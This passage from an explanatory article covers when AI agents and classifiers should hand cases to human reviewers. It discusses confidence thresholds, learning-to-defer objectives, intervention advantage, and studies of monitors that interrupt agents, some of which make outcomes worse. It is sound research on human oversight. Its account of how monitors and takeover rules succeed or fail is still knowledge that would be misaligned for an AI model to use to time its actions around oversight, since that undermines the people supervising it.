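| Overall accuracy if the same share went to review at random | about 80% | about 78% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 and ends up more accurate, because its confidence ranks its errors better. The row for random review, calculated from the other figures, shows the benefit of human labour alone. Any system that is right 73% of the time improves if people who are right 90% of the time take over a third of its work. Choosing the cases by confidence instead of at random adds about 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Sonnet 5.

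Both results depend on how accurate the reviewers are. If clinicians were right on only 75% of these cases, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Chatrath and colleagues note that reviewer accuracy may also change with the threshold, since changing the threshold changes the mix of cases reviewers see.

GLM-5.2 handed over only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated accuracy of 76.2%, but it failed the requirement because its lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so it qualified only when every case went to a human.

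For a target accuracy of 85%, every system had to hand over more than 90% of cases. This follows mostly from the study's assumptions. With the safety margin, the threshold had to give an overall accuracy of 90% on the first half of the cases, and the study assumed reviewers were 90% accurate. No system was that accurate on the cases it accepted, so accepting any would have pulled overall accuracy below 90%.

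### Learning to defer

A single value of h treats reviewers as equally good at every kind of case. In learning to defer, developers train the handoff rule on records of the human's answers as well as the machine's. Lin and colleagues give the usual objective. Let d be 1 if the system hands over a case and 0 if it acts. Training looks for the model and the handoff rule that minimise the average of

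(1 − d) × machine's loss + d × (human's loss + r)

The best rule hands over a case when the machine's expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If h is the same for every case, this is the same as the cost rule. Otherwise, two cases with the same confidence may need different decisions. Suppose the agent has a confidence of 0.80 on both a damaged parcel and a late one. Staff are right 98% of the time on the damaged parcel because they can see the damage in the photo, but they are right 80% of the time on the late one because they have only the tracking record that the agent has already read. If an error costs $500 and asking costs $10, handing over the damaged parcel saves $80 on average and handing over the late one loses $10, but any confidence threshold would treat the two parcels the same way.

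*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes abstention as a special case of deferral with one expert and a constant penalty. Even in that case, earlier work that Mao reviews found that a confidence threshold is generally not the best rule unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

Training such a rule is difficult because the number of errors changes in jumps, which gives the usual training algorithms no direction to improve in. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute for the error count. According to Lin and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common substitutes can give the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a substitute that avoids this by treating "defer" as an extra answer the model can choose. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train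 only the handoff rule, which suits those who buy their model from someone else.

The shop would also need staff to answer a sample of the claims that the agent normally accepts, because records of past handoffs can't show how well staff would do on them.

### Results with real clinicians

Much of the evidence on combining human and machine decisions comes from medicine. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. For fluid around the lungs, the system handed over 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, which accounts for both missed diagnoses and false alarms.

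CoDoC, introduced in 2023, uses a diagnostic AI tool's confidence to combine the tool's strengths with those of radiologists. The system in the CT study chooses between a radiologist and a deep-learning model when grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. This second system reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 74–92%.

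A human who takes over a case can still get help from the AI. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a handoff rule on chest X-rays that several people had already read. The rule could accept the AI's answer, ask a human, or ask a human and show them guidance from the AI. Choosing among these three options gave better results than ordinary learning to defer, the AI alone, humans alone, or humans who always received guidance.

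That comparison uses real human errors instead of an assumed error rate. But the readings came from an existing dataset, so they can't show how readers would behave in a clinic where they see only cases on which the AI had low confidence.

### Intervention advantage

In a run that is still going, the shop needs to know how much a handoff would change the outcome. Lin and colleagues call this the intervention advantage:

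intervention advantage = expected value of the outcome if someone steps in now − expected value if the agent continues

Two runs can both have an 80% risk of failure but differ in how much a takeover helps. Suppose a correctly settled case is worth $100 and a takeover costs $10. In one run, the agent has opened the wrong customer's file and has a 20% chance of recovering by itself. A member of staff would close the file and finish correctly 95% of the time, so taking over is worth $95 − $10 − $20 = $65 more than letting the agent continue. In the other run, the agent has emailed a customer's details to the wrong person. The case can end well only if the recipient deletes the message unread, which happens 20% of the time whether the agent or a member of staff asks, so a takeover would only lose $10. A takeover one step earlier, before the agent sent the email, could have prevented the mistake.

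In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in ALFWorld, the household simulator. They replayed runs by small open models to the same point and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert that knew the solution, or quitting. A failure score with a calibration error of only 0.06 was a poor guide to which option was best. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of the points and quitting at 48%.

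The researchers then kept the same inputs and type of predictor, but trained it to predict the value of a handoff instead of the risk of failure. The average loss compared with the best option fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a success is worth about 1. Recalibrating another confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the loss from its decisions unchanged.

They also tested handoffs to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks.

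| Rule | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Based on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Based on the predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% |

Some of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to quit, because the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of better handoffs. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where stepping in only meant asking the same model to check its answer. The method also needs a simulator for training.

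### Interventions that make things worse

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interrupting an agent whenever a second model predicted failure. In one set of tests, the agent succeeded 18.9% of the time without interruptions and 8.9–14.5% with them. Calibrating the warnings made little difference. In one example, the agent immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling that the question required.

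Better-chosen interruptions can improve the final outcome. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a monitor interrupted coding agents 242 times over 50 tasks, and the number of solved tasks rose from 15 to 22. The researchers judged 109 interruptions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. An alternative monitor interrupted 284 times, but only three interruptions were helpful, and it spoiled six runs while rescuing one.

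These monitors advise the agent rather than hand over to a person, so the results don't directly measure the value of a human takeover. They show that an accurate alarm isn't enough to improve the outcome. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and allowing the same number of attempts for each action being compared. Otherwise a retry may look useful only because the agent got a second chance.

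### Does the warning come in time?

Agents in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests usually made their first mistake (a step that led away from the goal) early and with high confidence. Few of those runs succeeded.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a mistake | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first mistake | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
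| Average confidence in that step | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Runs that later made up the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Runs that still succeeded | 10.0% | 7.8% |

If a human took over only when step confidence fell below 0.8, a typical first mistake would not trigger a handover. The agents often got back to where they had been before the mistake, but used some of their 50 steps doing so. Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs fail because of the time spent undoing the damage. Task difficulty could explain part of the link between mistakes and failure, since hard tasks cause both. The published figures imply success rates of about 78% for Qwen and 71% for Llama in runs without a mistake.

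Waiting for the agent's success forecast to fall doesn't solve the problem, because both models' forecasts were far too high late in the run. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether a takeover after the first mistake would have saved these runs. Zhang and colleagues' results in the same simulator suggest it could have saved some, since an expert could still rescue many runs with a high risk of failure.

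The time available to intervene depends on what the agent does next. Waiting gives the operator more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but Lin and colleagues point out that it also risks an irreversible action. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 3 and issues the payment at step 9, a warning at step 8 lets staff correct the order before any money moves. If the warning comes at step 10, they have to try to recover the payment.
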